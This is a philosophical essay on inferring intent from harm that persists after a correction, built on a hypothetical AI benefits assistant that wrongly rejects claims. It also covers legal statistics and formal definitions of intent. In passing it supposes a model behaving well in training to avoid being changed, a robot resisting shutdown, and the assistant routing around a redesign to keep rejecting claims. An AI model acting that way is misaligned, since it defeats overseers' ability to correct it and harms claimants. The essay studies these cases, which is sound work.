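Suppose somebody radios Strategic Bomber to tell him about the school, and he replies that he knows. If he flies again the next day, after a second message, the children's deaths still do nothing to help him destroy the plant. Telling people about a harm helps them foresee it, but foreseeing a result more clearly doesn't make them intend it. Strategic Bomber is a useful test for any argument that infers intent from persistence, because he knows about the harm from the start and could persist for years without aiming at it.

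Being told about the harm does change whether he causes it intentionally. Once the man on the balcony has read the note, he can no longer give the answer Anscombe describes, "I did not know I was doing that". If asked why he is soaking his neighbour's washing, he has to say that he is watering his tomatoes despite the effect on it. In Duff's terms, he used to wet the sheets unintentionally and now wets them intentionally, because her washing is something he ought to consider. It is therefore right to say "it's no accident any more", but wrong to conclude that he waters the plants *in order to* wet the sheets. That mistake is easy to make because the English words "intentional" and "intended" are so alike.

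A correction also forces a new choice. Before the note, the man may never have thought about his neighbour's washing, let alone weighed it against anything. After it, he decides each evening knowing the harm, or deliberately avoids thinking about it. His persistence therefore shows roughly how much her sheets matter to him compared with the trouble of keeping them dry. If all he needs is a few cheap drip trays, her sheets evidently matter very little to him. He can be blamed for that indifference, but it isn't malice.

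The inference gets stronger the easier it is to stop. If the tomatoes would do equally well with water at seven in the morning, when the line is empty, and she has told him so, his need to water them no longer explains why he does it in the evening. Habit might still explain it, or irritation at being told what to do. But continuing after a correction is stronger evidence when the correction offered an easy alternative than when it only reported the harm, because an agent who doesn't want the harm has little reason to refuse the alternative.

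A harm can become intended after a correction if someone starts using it as a means to an end. Before the first audit, nobody at the benefits office could have been using the wrongful rejections to save money, because nobody knew about them. Suppose a finance officer reads the audit, notices that the rejections keep spending down, and argues for keeping the assistant for that reason. She is now using the rejections to save money. A colleague who reads the same audit may want to keep the assistant only because he dreads a backlog. Both know about the harm and want to keep the assistant, but if a repair ended the wrongful rejections tomorrow, he would be delighted and she would have to find the savings elsewhere. Her new reason for acting made the harm intended, and anyone who claims that a harm has become intended needs evidence of a similar change.

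### Objections to the distinction

Henry Sidgwick rejected this use of the word in *Methods of Ethics*. For exact moral or legal discussion, he thought it best to count as intended every consequence that the agent foresees as certain or probable. He argued that nobody can escape responsibility for a bad result by pleading that they did not desire it, either for its own sake or as a means. Such results are "clearly chosen or willed by us". On this definition, both pilots intend to kill the children, and the man on the balcony intends wet sheets from the moment he reads the note. The constitutive reading would then be nearly true, though for a reason its supporters might not welcome. Foresight would determine whether an effect was intended, so a man who had noticed the dripping by himself would have intended it all along, without any correction.

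Sidgwick was right that people can't escape responsibility for harm by not desiring it, but it doesn't follow that they intended it. People are often responsible for harm they did not intend, and a careless driver is responsible for harm she did not even foresee. Sidgwick also admits that when we talk about the intention of an act, we usually have desired consequences in mind, so he is recommending a new usage more than describing the existing one. The new usage would be awkward, because a surgeon who attempts a desperate operation, knowing that the patient will probably die of it, would intend the patient's death. Duff gives another example, in which a man opens a factory in a poor district because labour is cheap there, and foresees that it will help the unemployed. If foresight were enough for intention, he would intend to help them and could take credit for it, which seems wrong.

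Anscombe's own attack on Sidgwick was fiercer. *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* (Cavanaugh, 2014) quotes her as tracing consequentialism, a later theory that she named and called "a shallow philosophy", to Sidgwick's definition. She complained that the theory made respectable the considerations that people would once have regarded as temptations. That may be a reason to regret the definition's influence, but it doesn't show that the definition is mistaken.

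A harder problem for the standard view is how to separate the means from whatever comes with it. Duff imagines someone who cuts off Pat's head to test a new guillotine and insists that he intended only the decapitation, and that Pat's death was a side effect. Nobody would accept this, yet the failure test appears to support him, since the guillotine would have passed its trial even if Pat had lived. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney describes the general worry that what looks like an intended harm may turn out to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen harm close beside it. Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem with the Terror Bomber case, in which the bomber strictly needs the children only to *seem* dead until the war is over.

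One reply is that some results are too close to separate, so that anyone who intends decapitation intends death. This requires a standard for how close is too close, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. Warren Quinn instead asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement. Terror Bomber does this to the children whether he needs them to be dead or only to appear dead, while Strategic Bomber has no use for them. Quinn's test covers the cases that matter most, but it also covers some acts that people want to permit, such as a soldier deliberately using his own body to shield his friends from a grenade.

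The finance officer at the benefits office might say that she only wanted fewer payments and never wanted *valid* claims to fail. In a sense this is true, because refusing an invalid claim would have saved as much money. Duff's treatment of circumstances applies fairly well to her case. A man who takes an umbrella because it is raining, knowing that it is Ian's, cannot plead that any umbrella would have done. He takes it despite its being Ian's. The finance officer likewise intends to refuse claims despite knowing that some of them are valid, and the refusals are her means of saving money. She could say that the claims' validity was no part of her reason, but not that the claimants' loss was a side effect, since the money she saves is the money they don't get.

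T. M. Scanlon accepts that people have intentions but denies that intentions usually determine what they may do. As Cavanaugh presents the argument, from Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), double effect is appealing because people confuse two uses of a moral principle. An agent can use a principle to decide whether an act is permissible, and a critic can use it to assess how well the agent decided. The agent's reasons matter greatly to the critic, but permissibility usually depends on the expected effects and the available alternatives. A pilot, for example, can check the conditions for using deadly force in war without examining his own motives. Such force is permissible only if it can be expected to bring a military advantage, does as little harm to civilians as is compatible with that advantage, and is proportionate to it.

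Scanlon describes a woman who hates a man in need of rescue. She saves him only because his heir, a political opponent of hers, would otherwise have more money to spend on a campaign. She cannot make herself see a better reason on the spot, so she can only choose between rescuing him and leaving him. She should obviously rescue him, and her motive counts against her without making the rescue wrong.

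Cavanaugh first replies that moral rules are for competent agents, who can act for decent reasons, and that defenders of double effect mostly discuss optional acts, whereas this rescue is a duty. That limits what the example shows but doesn't really answer it. His second reply is better. To condemn terror bombing, Scanlon has to claim that killing civilians is not a military advantage even if it shortens the war by breaking public morale. Cavanaugh calls this ad hoc, and Scanlon does seem to be relying on the pilot's aim under another name. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, is more sympathetic to Scanlon. He thinks the critique may overlook how useful double effect is in particular dilemmas, but he defends Scanlon's wider approach, which assesses an act's meaning, its permissibility and the blame for it separately.

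Even if Scanlon is right, the two pilots still differ, and his argument only limits how that difference can be used. This helps anyone dealing with the benefits office after the second audit. Whether the office may go on using the assistant depends on the 54 valid claims in every thousand that it wrongly rejects, on what those rejections do to people, and on whether there is a better way to decide claims. It depends little on the managers' motives. An auditor who spends six months trying to prove a hidden purpose before asking anyone to switch the assistant off has probably wasted the claimants' time. Motives become important when people ask how much to blame the managers, or whether to trust them with the replacement.

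### What ordinary people call intentional

Ordinary people don't always observe the distinction between intent and effect, which suggests that it is less natural than philosophers suppose. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe put a short story to people in a Manhattan park. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of those who heard this version, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. The chairman is equally indifferent in both versions, and by the failure test he intends neither result.

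Philosophers and psychologists have argued over the explanation ever since. One suggestion is that people call a result intentional because they think it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gilbert Harman had spotted the pattern in 1976, and uses a runaway trolley to show the problem it raises. Readers may say that someone who diverts the trolley on to a workman to spare a rare wildflower intended his death, but that someone who does so to save five other people merely foresaw it. If disapproval explains the difference, readers are choosing the word to fit a moral verdict they have already reached, and can't use it to justify that verdict.

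Another explanation is that people are making no mistake. Duff's account, which predates the experiment, fits their answers. Harm to the environment was a reason against the programme, so the chairman caused it intentionally by going ahead despite that reason. A benefit to the environment was no reason against the programme, and he did not act for the sake of the benefit, so he did not help intentionally. A third explanation is that people who have to answer yes or no may say "intentionally" because "no" would sound like excusing the chairman. Of the three explanations, only the distortion theory implies that most respondents are confused about an everyday word.

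Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012), in *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, came closer to the legal question. They asked people to assign liability to an employer who harmed an employee, and varied what the employer knew and wanted. Participants treated an employer who knew that harm would follow like one who intended it, as American civil law does. Unlike the law, they imposed the same liability on an employer who knew only of a risk, even a low one. But when asked for the best description of that employer's state of mind, they did not call it intentional. They could tell the mental states apart, but their moral reaction had more influence on the penalty. This gives some support to the conversational explanation of Knobe's result, because people seem to draw the distinction when given the words for it.

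Not knowing *who* would get hurt made no difference to participants, so they would probably have little sympathy for benefits office managers who say they couldn't tell whose claims would fail. Not knowing *when* the harm would happen reduced judgements of intentionality, and not knowing *how* it would happen reduced them sharply, along with the penalties. That last result is a little worrying, since managers who never investigate why an assistant rejects valid claims might be treated more leniently than managers who do.

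Beliefs about intent also affect how bad a harm looks. Scientific American's *But I didn't mean it!* describes experiments by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske in which a chief executive's bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. The loss was the same in every version, but people judged it more damaging when they thought he had caused it deliberately. This is a reason to measure a persistent harm before forming a view of the motive.

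For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave some participants scenarios in which a person acted and gave others the same scenarios with a machine instead. Participants tended to judge the people by their intentions and the machines by the outcome. If that holds for benefits claims, a claimant wrongly rejected by a clerk will question the clerk's motives, while one wrongly rejected by the assistant will look mainly at the harm.

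All these experiments measure how people judge intent. The chairman's reasons for acting do not depend on those judgments, and a majority vote cannot show what a clerk or an AI model aims at. But the results suggest that if a panel asks its members whether the benefits office harmed claimants "intentionally", yes or no, they will probably say yes to mean that the office deserves blame. The panel would learn more by offering "in order to save money", "knowing that it would happen" and "knowing that it might" as separate answers.

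## Checking that the harm is a pattern and that the correction arrived

The accusation "they were told, and it kept happening" assumes that the harm is more than a run of bad luck, that the correction reached whatever was causing it, and that the system could have done what the correction required. A panel needs to check these assumptions before it asks about intent. People tend to skip these checks because repetition looks like proof. Courts have long relied on repetition as evidence, sometimes with good reason and sometimes with disastrous results.

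### The brides in the bath

George Joseph Smith married eight times, and three of his wives died in the bath. *The Brides in the Bath* (Brooke, 2016) describes the deaths of Bessie Mundy in 1912, Alice Burnham in 1913 and Margaret Lofty in 1914. Each had made a will in Smith's favour, and before each death he had taken her to a doctor to report fits, headaches or general frailty. Doctors attributed all three deaths to a fit or a faint. Then Alice's brother read about Margaret's death in a newspaper and went to the police.

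In 1915 prosecutors tried Smith for the murder of Bessie Mundy alone, but they asked the judge to let the jury hear about the other two deaths. English law did not let them use other crimes to show that Smith was the sort of man who would commit this one. But an earlier ruling allowed such evidence if it bore on whether an act was "designed or accidental". The judge admitted it, and the jury convicted Smith in twenty-two minutes. The appeal court upheld the judge's decision in *Rex v. Smith* (1915).

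Lawyers call this reasoning the doctrine of chances. One bride might slip in the bath, but it is hard to believe that three brides of the same man all did. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, in a 1990 article excerpted alongside *Rex v. Smith*, says that jurors need only ask whether so many accidents would plausibly happen to one person, without considering the defendant's character. He discusses a Ms Woods, who was on trial for killing a child. Over twenty-five years, her children had suffered twenty episodes of cyanosis, a sign of too little oxygen. Suppose that 2 per cent of American children had such an episode in that time, but 20 per cent of hers did. Then either somebody caused some of the episodes or she was extraordinarily unlucky.

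Rothstein replies in *Comment* that the jurors are still reasoning from a propensity, though perhaps not the kind the law means to exclude. American courts have also had trouble with the doctrine. *State v. Richins* lists Utah's four conditions for using it: materiality, similarity, independence and frequency. According to Garland, the Utah Supreme Court has since abandoned the doctrine in *State v. Green* (2023). The court still allowed evidence of the defendant's other acts in that case under the ordinary rules.

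Independence matters most when the doctrine is applied to an AI system. Three accidental drownings would be independent events, which is why all three happening is so improbable. An AI model's errors are seldom independent. A single fault in how the benefits assistant reads scanned pages could produce all fifty rejections for missing documents. Once the fault exists, fifty errors are hardly more surprising than five. Repetition can therefore rule out chance, but it can't show whether the cause is a design or a defect. Smith's jury also had evidence about the wills and the money to help answer that question.

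### The case of Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a Dutch children's nurse who came under suspicion in 2001, after a child in her care died suddenly. Her hospital reviewed 1,029 shifts on the ward and found eight incidents (emergencies in which a patient needed resuscitation), all during her 142 shifts. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist acting as the court's statistician, added figures from two wards at another hospital where she had worked. He calculated that the probability of a nurse being present at so many incidents by chance was less than one in 342 million. A court sentenced her to life imprisonment in 2003, and an appeal court convicted her of seven murders the next year.

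*On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) explains what was wrong with the calculation. Elffers worked out a probability for each ward and multiplied the three together. With that method, a nurse with an ordinary record on each of a hundred wards, one that half of all nurses would match, would get a probability of one half multiplied by itself a hundred times. That number is minute, although nothing unusual has happened. Elffers also tested the suspicion on the same figures that had raised it. He tried to correct for this by multiplying one result by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, but he could equally have used the number of nurses in the hospital or the country. When Meester and colleagues set aside the first hospital's figures and used only the second's, the probability came to 0.022, or about one in 45.

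Elffers had also assumed that every nurse was equally likely to meet an incident on a given shift. In fact nurses work different shifts with different patients, and they differ in how readily they call a doctor. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, gave each nurse her own rate of incidents. The three wards together had 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, so an average nurse would expect about 3.13 in de Berk's 201 shifts. If rates vary between nurses according to what statisticians call an exponential distribution, the chance of meeting at least 14 is

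(3.13 ÷ 4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021,

or about one in 49. That distribution is an assumption, and it allows for a lot of variation, since in two-thirds of pairs one nurse would have at least twice the other's rate. But Elffers's assumption of no variation at all was no better supported, and replacing it turned a near-impossibility into a mildly unusual event.

The figures were also unreliable. People who already suspected de Berk had compiled them in a hurry. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) reports that one event first attributed to her had happened while she was on holiday, and that it then stopped counting as an incident. The appeal judges said that statistical calculation played no part in their verdict. Yet several medical experts had classed events as suspicious explicitly because she was there, so her presence helped create the pattern that the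 court held against her.

Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) explain the common confusion about probability behind all this in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work. People easily mistake it for the probability that only chance was at work. The two can differ enormously, just as nearly every dog has four legs but most four-legged animals are not dogs. There are many millions of nurses and doctors in the world, so some innocent ones will have a one-in-a-million run of deaths among their patients.

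A run of harm that isn't due to chance may still have an innocent cause. De Berk was a well-regarded nurse who had moved up to harder tasks, and at about the same time her hospital began sending babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward. Green and colleagues also describe a rise in deaths on an English neonatal ward that raised similar suspicions, until a statistician identified the date it began and a neonatologist recognised it as the date the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula.

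Elffers himself had told the court that ruling out chance did not prove murder. He suggested that de Berk might be a bad nurse, might have had harder shifts or might have been set up. Skipr's *Chronologisch overzicht zaak Lucia de B* records that in March 2010 the prosecutor asked for her acquittal because nobody could establish a cause of death, let alone show that anyone had caused the deaths. RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010) reports that the court found no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases.

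Anyone investigating an AI system can make the same mistakes. If auditors look for bad decisions only where the assistant worked, they will find them there. They should decide what counts as a wrongful rejection before they open the files, and whoever classifies the rejections should not know whether a clerk or the assistant made them. They should also find out what else changed when the trouble began, such as the scanner or the claim form.

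### What the two audits can show

In the first audit at the benefits office, the assistant wrongly rejected 60 of 1,000 valid claims. If the auditors drew those claims at random, the true rate is probably between 4.5 and 7.5 per cent, so the errors are more than a few odd cases. The second audit found 54 wrongful rejections in a new set of 1,000 claims, so the evidence for a pattern no longer comes only from the figures that first caused alarm. The case against de Berk relied largely on figures of that kind.

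The assistant may still not be the cause of the pattern. If the office's clerks also wrongly reject about 6 per cent of similar claims, the cause is probably in the forms or the rules, and replacing the assistant with clerks would not help. Neither audit included clerks, so the auditors need to measure the clerks' error rate on similar claims before they attribute the errors to the assistant.

The fall from 60 to 54 looks like a small improvement. To see whether it could be chance, a statistician divides the difference between the two rates by the variation that sampling alone would produce. The combined rate is 5.7 per cent, so the calculation is

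z = (0.060 − 0.054) ÷ √(0.057 × 0.943 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.6.

The written instruction had no measurable effect. By convention, a difference counts as detectable if z is about 2 or more. If the instruction had done nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in more than half of such pairs of audits.

The instruction may still have had an effect. The figures are compatible with a true fall of about 26 rejections per thousand, and also with a rise of about 14. The auditors would need about 23,000 claims in each audit to reliably detect a real fall from 60 to 54 per thousand. But two audits of a thousand claims each would probably have revealed a fall to 33 or below. If the instruction had ended most of the 50 rejections for missing documents, as the office hoped, the second audit would almost certainly have shown it.

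A cheaper and more sensitive test is to run the same files through the assistant with and without the instruction, so that the comparison doesn't depend on whether one batch of claims was harder than the other. AI models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditors should repeat each run several times. If decisions made with and without the instruction differ no more than decisions from repeated runs under the same conditions, the instruction is either missing or ineffective.

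### Four ways to correct a language model

Suppose the benefits assistant is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use does not change them. Beyond its weights, the model has only the text of the current conversation to work from, and this office starts a new conversation for each claim. So what we can conclude from continued harm depends on how someone tried to correct the assistant.

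The weakest form of correction is a message in the chat. A claimant might point out that the payslip is on page three, and the assistant might apologise and accept the claim. The next claimant's conversation begins without that message, so if the assistant makes the same mistake there, it has not disregarded the correction. Some products save notes from one conversation and supply them to later ones, so an investigator should check whether this one did. A repeated error within the same conversation is more informative, because the assistant had the message and still failed to act on it.

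A standing instruction, which developers call a system prompt, is text that the software puts at the start of every conversation. It reaches every decision, but often along with pages of other instructions that may outweigh it. The assistant may also misread it. If the instruction says not to reject claimants who have supplied a payslip, an assistant that doesn't recognise a photographed payslip may apply it faithfully and still reject the claim. If the harm continues, the instruction did not control the result. The model might be refusing the correction, since it had it each time, but misreading would look the same in the audit.

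Further training changes the model itself by adjusting its weights so that the answers developers want become more likely. It gives the model no message to obey or defy, so it makes little sense to say that the model "ignored" its training. If the harm persists, the training failed to change the tendency that causes it, perhaps because the practice files were tidier than real ones. A model might in principle behave well during training to avoid being changed, but showing that would take experiments on corrected models, because a count of later errors can't establish why they occurred.

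A redesign changes what the software around the model allows, as when the office removed "missing documents" from the grounds for rejection. It works whether or not the model understands the reason for it. If rejections for missing documents had continued, the most likely explanation would be that the change wasn't installed properly. Substitution, as in the third audit, needs a separate test.

The "written instruction" that the benefits office sent out might have been an email to staff or a new line in the system prompt. If it was an email, it never reached the assistant. The auditors can settle this in an afternoon by reading the exact text the assistant received for a few of the rejected claims.

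### Could the assistant have complied?

Even if the instruction reached the assistant, the assistant may have been unable to follow it. A person who can't do what a correction requires, like the pupil with Tourette's syndrome, has not refused to do it, and neither has an AI model that can't tell a valid claim from an invalid one. Inability is easier to test in a model than in a pupil, because an investigator can give the model the same file repeatedly under different conditions.

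If the assistant accepts a claim when someone types out the payslip but rejects it when the payslip is a photograph, it probably has trouble reading images. If it fails with every format and wording tried, the case is probably too hard for it, though another wording might still work. An assistant that gets a difficult file right three times in ten has some ability, but one success doesn't show that it will succeed every time.

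The assistant may instead have conflicting instructions. An older line in the system prompt might require it to reject any claim whose documents are not fully legible. It then can't follow both that line and the new one when a payslip is genuine but blurred. If it keeps rejecting such claims, that shows only that the old line prevailed, and whoever left both in place is at fault. Deleting the old line and running the files again would show whether the conflict caused the rejections.

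Sometimes the fix itself is faulty. Telling an assistant to stop rejecting valid claims does little if it misclassifies those claims as invalid. Or the office's software might drop every attachment after the first before the file reaches the model, in which case a better-worded instruction will not help because the documents are missing. Comparing the file the claimant sent with the one the model received would show whether this happened.

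We can reasonably say the assistant refused the correction only if these explanations fail. It must have received the correction, been able to follow it and had no contrary instruction, yet still have rejected the claims. For example, it would be suspicious if the assistant handled photographed payslips well in tests but rejected them in live cases, though a difference between the two sets of files might still explain this. Even refusal wouldn't show that the harm was its aim, just as it didn't for the man on the balcony.

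If the assistant can't read photographs, that excuses it for rejecting people who send them. But a manager who learns of the problem and lets the rejections continue can't use the same excuse for himself or the office.

### What persistence adds: a first calculation

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It combines how likely each explanation was beforehand with how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Suppose that before the second audit an investigator considers three explanations for the wrongful rejections and assumes that only one is true. The assistant may aim at rejections, the correction may have missed the mechanism that produces them (for example, because it never reached the model), or the cases may be too hard for the assistant. The figures in this table are invented.

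| Explanation | Chance before the second audit | Chance of persistence if it is true | Product | Chance after the second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant aims at rejections | 5% | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 4.9% |
| The correction missed the mechanism | 55% | 0.95 | 0.5225 | 56.3% |
| The cases are too hard for it | 40% | 0.90 | 0.3600 | 38.8% |

The products add up to 0.9275, the overall probability that the harm would persist. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The chance that the assistant aims at rejections was 5 per cent before the audit and is still about 5 per cent. The accusation is right that the harm continued after a correction, but the investigator has learned almost nothing about intent, because continued harm was likely under every explanation.

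In the benefits case, the main result hardly depends on the starting figure, even if that figure is arbitrary. An investigator who began at 30 per cent, and kept the other two explanations in the same proportion, would end at about 29, because the figures in the middle column are so close together. By contrast, when the econometrician Aart de Vos used Bayes' rule to put the chance of de Berk's guilt at close to 90 per cent, Meester and colleagues objected that his figures could hardly be justified and that different ones would have given a very different answer.

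The two probabilities need not be close. Suppose the auditors had confirmed before the second audit that the instruction reached the model on every claim, and had seen the assistant handle similar files correctly. The chance of the harm persisting under the two innocent explanations might then have been only 0.10. With the same starting figures, 54 wrongful rejections would have raised the chance of an aim from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent. The checks on arrival and ability therefore help the accuser as well as protecting the innocent, because the second audit is almost worthless as evidence of an aim without them. Even 32 per cent is far from proof, and to get much further an investigator needs an observation that would be expected from an aim but not from a defect.

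## Testing whether a system aims at the harm

The third audit at the benefits office may have provided such an observation. After the office removed "missing documents" as a ground for rejection, the assistant rejected nearly as many valid claims as before, all for "doubtful identity". Someone who wants a result will look for another way to get it when the first is blocked, whereas a defect usually stays where it is. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists and philosophers have tried to turn this idea into a test for both machines and people.

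### The same end by different routes

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified things by what they do rather than what they are made of. They argued that some machines have a purpose of their own. A torpedo that seeks its target has one because it steers by negative feedback, meaning that the size of its error at each moment controls how it steers. A clock has none because its movement tends towards no final state, although its maker had a purpose. A gun has none either, because anyone can fire it at random.

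A system can have a purpose in this sense and keep failing to achieve it. The three describe patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, spilling the water. He is still trying to drink, so he is a counterexample to Beer's slogan, like the cancer hospital.

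The definition is loose, as they admitted, because behaviour counts as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) describes two firmer criteria that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed in 1977. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means that a system keeps to its goal when disturbed because its parts adjust to compensate. The human body, for instance, keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent whether a person has been drinking or sweating. The second audit did not show persistence in this sense, because the harm continued after the written instruction but nothing suggests that the assistant made any adjustment to compensate. The third audit looks more like plasticity.

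The standard counterexample is a ball in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom wherever it is released and rolls back if nudged. It reaches the same end by different routes and despite disturbance, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel, following Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 analysis, excluded the ball by adding a condition called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the part that makes the correction must be able to vary independently of the disturbance. A torpedo's rudder meets this condition because it could have stayed still when the target turned. The bowl has no such separate part, since the slope and gravity fix the ball's return at every point.

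The biologist Ernst Mayr excluded such cases differently, by requiring an internal program that guides the process. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, though it seems to have no goal, and that people recognise goals without seeing a program. Okasha replies that how we recognise a goal is a separate question from what makes something a goal. So an auditor might detect an aim by watching the assistant switch grounds, but the aim itself would consist in how the assistant reaches its decisions. If it reaches them the way the ball reaches the bottom of the bowl, switching grounds is not a sign of an aim.

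It can also be hard to tell which result a system aims at. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Wright thought their goal was to keep the light around them constant, although the benefit was a steady oxygen supply. (Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators.) Light and oxygen vary together in a pond, so watching the plankton won't show which one they follow, but an experimenter can find out by changing the light with a lamp. In the benefits office, a rejection both keeps money in the budget and closes a file. To tell which result the system aims at, an investigator needs a way to change one without the other.

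What a system does once it has a result is one clue to whether it was aiming at that result. Like Nagel, Barandiaran and Rama require a goal-directed action to compensate for disturbances or switch strategy. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, they also require it to end in the right way, for instance with the system registering success and moving on. A person looking for her keys stops when she finds them. If someone gives a system the result in advance and it carries on exactly as before, it was probably aiming at something else.

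### Giving the agent the result in advance

Computer scientists have built formal definitions of intention on this idea. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) assume an agent that scores every outcome and chooses the action with the best expected score. Roughly, the agent intends a result if it would not have acted if the action had made no difference to that result. In one example, Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance, so Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it made no difference to Rufus, but he would still have planted it if it made no difference to Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

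The rough version fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. Suppose each death is worth 50 points to him, and either alone is reason enough to plant the bomb. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the rough version implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of results that would leave him no reason to act if all of them were already settled. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

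Their definition also depends on which alternatives the investigator compares. They describe someone who can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 points to him, the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1, and saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. Saving the pair is worth 8.5 and saving George is worth 9, so he saves George. If the investigator compares this choice with doing nothing, he acts only to save George. If the investigator compares it with saving the pair, he also acts to protect his shoes, which seems right. An auditor also has to choose which alternatives to compare. If the assistant could have passed a doubtful file to a clerk, comparing rejection only with approval may miss part of the reason the assistant rejected it.

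Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revised this approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They noticed that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count a result as intended only if it is the best one possible, which gives the wrong answer when the best result depends on luck. For example, a video app might earn the most when a user falls asleep with it running. Under the earlier definition, the app's algorithm intends people to watch only when they are asleep, although it cannot put anyone to sleep.

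Under their own definition, an agent intended a result if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same result. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because leaving the garage alone would have suited him just as well if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have wanted the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed without it. The definition also covers results that an agent wants only as a means to something else. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would have no need to resist if nobody could switch it off.

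Suppose the assistant in the benefits office always chooses the decision that earns it more points, and it is reviewing a valid claim. The investigator imagines that the claimant will certainly go unpaid, even if the assistant approves the claim.

| What earns points | Reject | Approve | Approve, with non-payment guaranteed | Is non-payment intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping money | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
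| Closing files fast | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |

When the assistant earns points for saving money, approving the claim is normally worth nothing because the office pays out. If the office is guaranteed to keep its money either way, approval is worth 2, the same as rejection. The assistant's only reason to reject was that the claimant would not be paid, so it intended the non-payment. When the assistant earns points for speed, approval is worth 1 because it takes longer, and guaranteeing non-payment doesn't change that. Rejection is still worth more, so non-payment was not the reason for it. A guarantee that approval would be just as fast would raise its value to 2, so the assistant intended to close the file quickly.

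The assistant can also have both motives. Suppose it gets one point for keeping the money and one for closing the file fast, so denial earns 2 and approval earns 0. If approval were guaranteed to keep the money, it would earn only 1, and the same goes for closing the file fast. With both guaranteed, it would earn 2. Ward and colleagues take the smallest set of results that makes approval score as well as denial, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did for Louis, so the assistant intends both. An office therefore can't clear its assistant by showing that the assistant also had an innocent reason.

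The assistant that works for speed may still obliquely intend the harm. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adds oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. A side effect is obliquely intended if its probability is above some high threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose. The second condition covers actions that are unlikely to succeed. Ashton imagines a plane owner who plants a bomb on his plane for the insurance money. The bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, so the passengers will probably live. But if the plan works they will almost certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

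It is harder to say what this implies for the benefits office. Rejecting a claim makes non-payment practically certain, but the harm is the non-payment of a *valid* claim, and the assistant may have judged this one invalid. Someone who decides to keep the assistant running is in a different position. At the second audit's rate of 5.4 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a hundred valid claims is

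1 − 0.946¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.996.

That is above any sensible threshold, though it doesn't identify who will be refused. Oblique intention is therefore easier to attribute to a manager who has read the audit than to the assistant, which decides one file at a time.

Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is less convincing. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), an algorithm directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, could foresee causing it, and aimed at it. But Ashton also accepts an "implicit aim", which exists whenever some available alternative was less likely to cause the result. He defends this with the example of a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head and can hardly deny that he meant harm. However, nearly every avoidable side effect passes the same test. The man on the balcony could have lowered the chance of wetting the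 sheets by not watering his tomatoes, so he would directly intend wet sheets from the evening he read the note. This clause largely removes the distinction Ashton wants to keep between direct and oblique intent.

### From points to behaviour

The table is based on the assumption that the assistant pursues whatever earns points, but a trained system may not. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on the standard version, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and went on to the end. It had learned to go right, although they had rewarded it for getting coins. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, did go for the coin wherever it was. An investigator can therefore learn from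 the office's reward scheme what the developers encouraged, but not necessarily what the assistant aims at.

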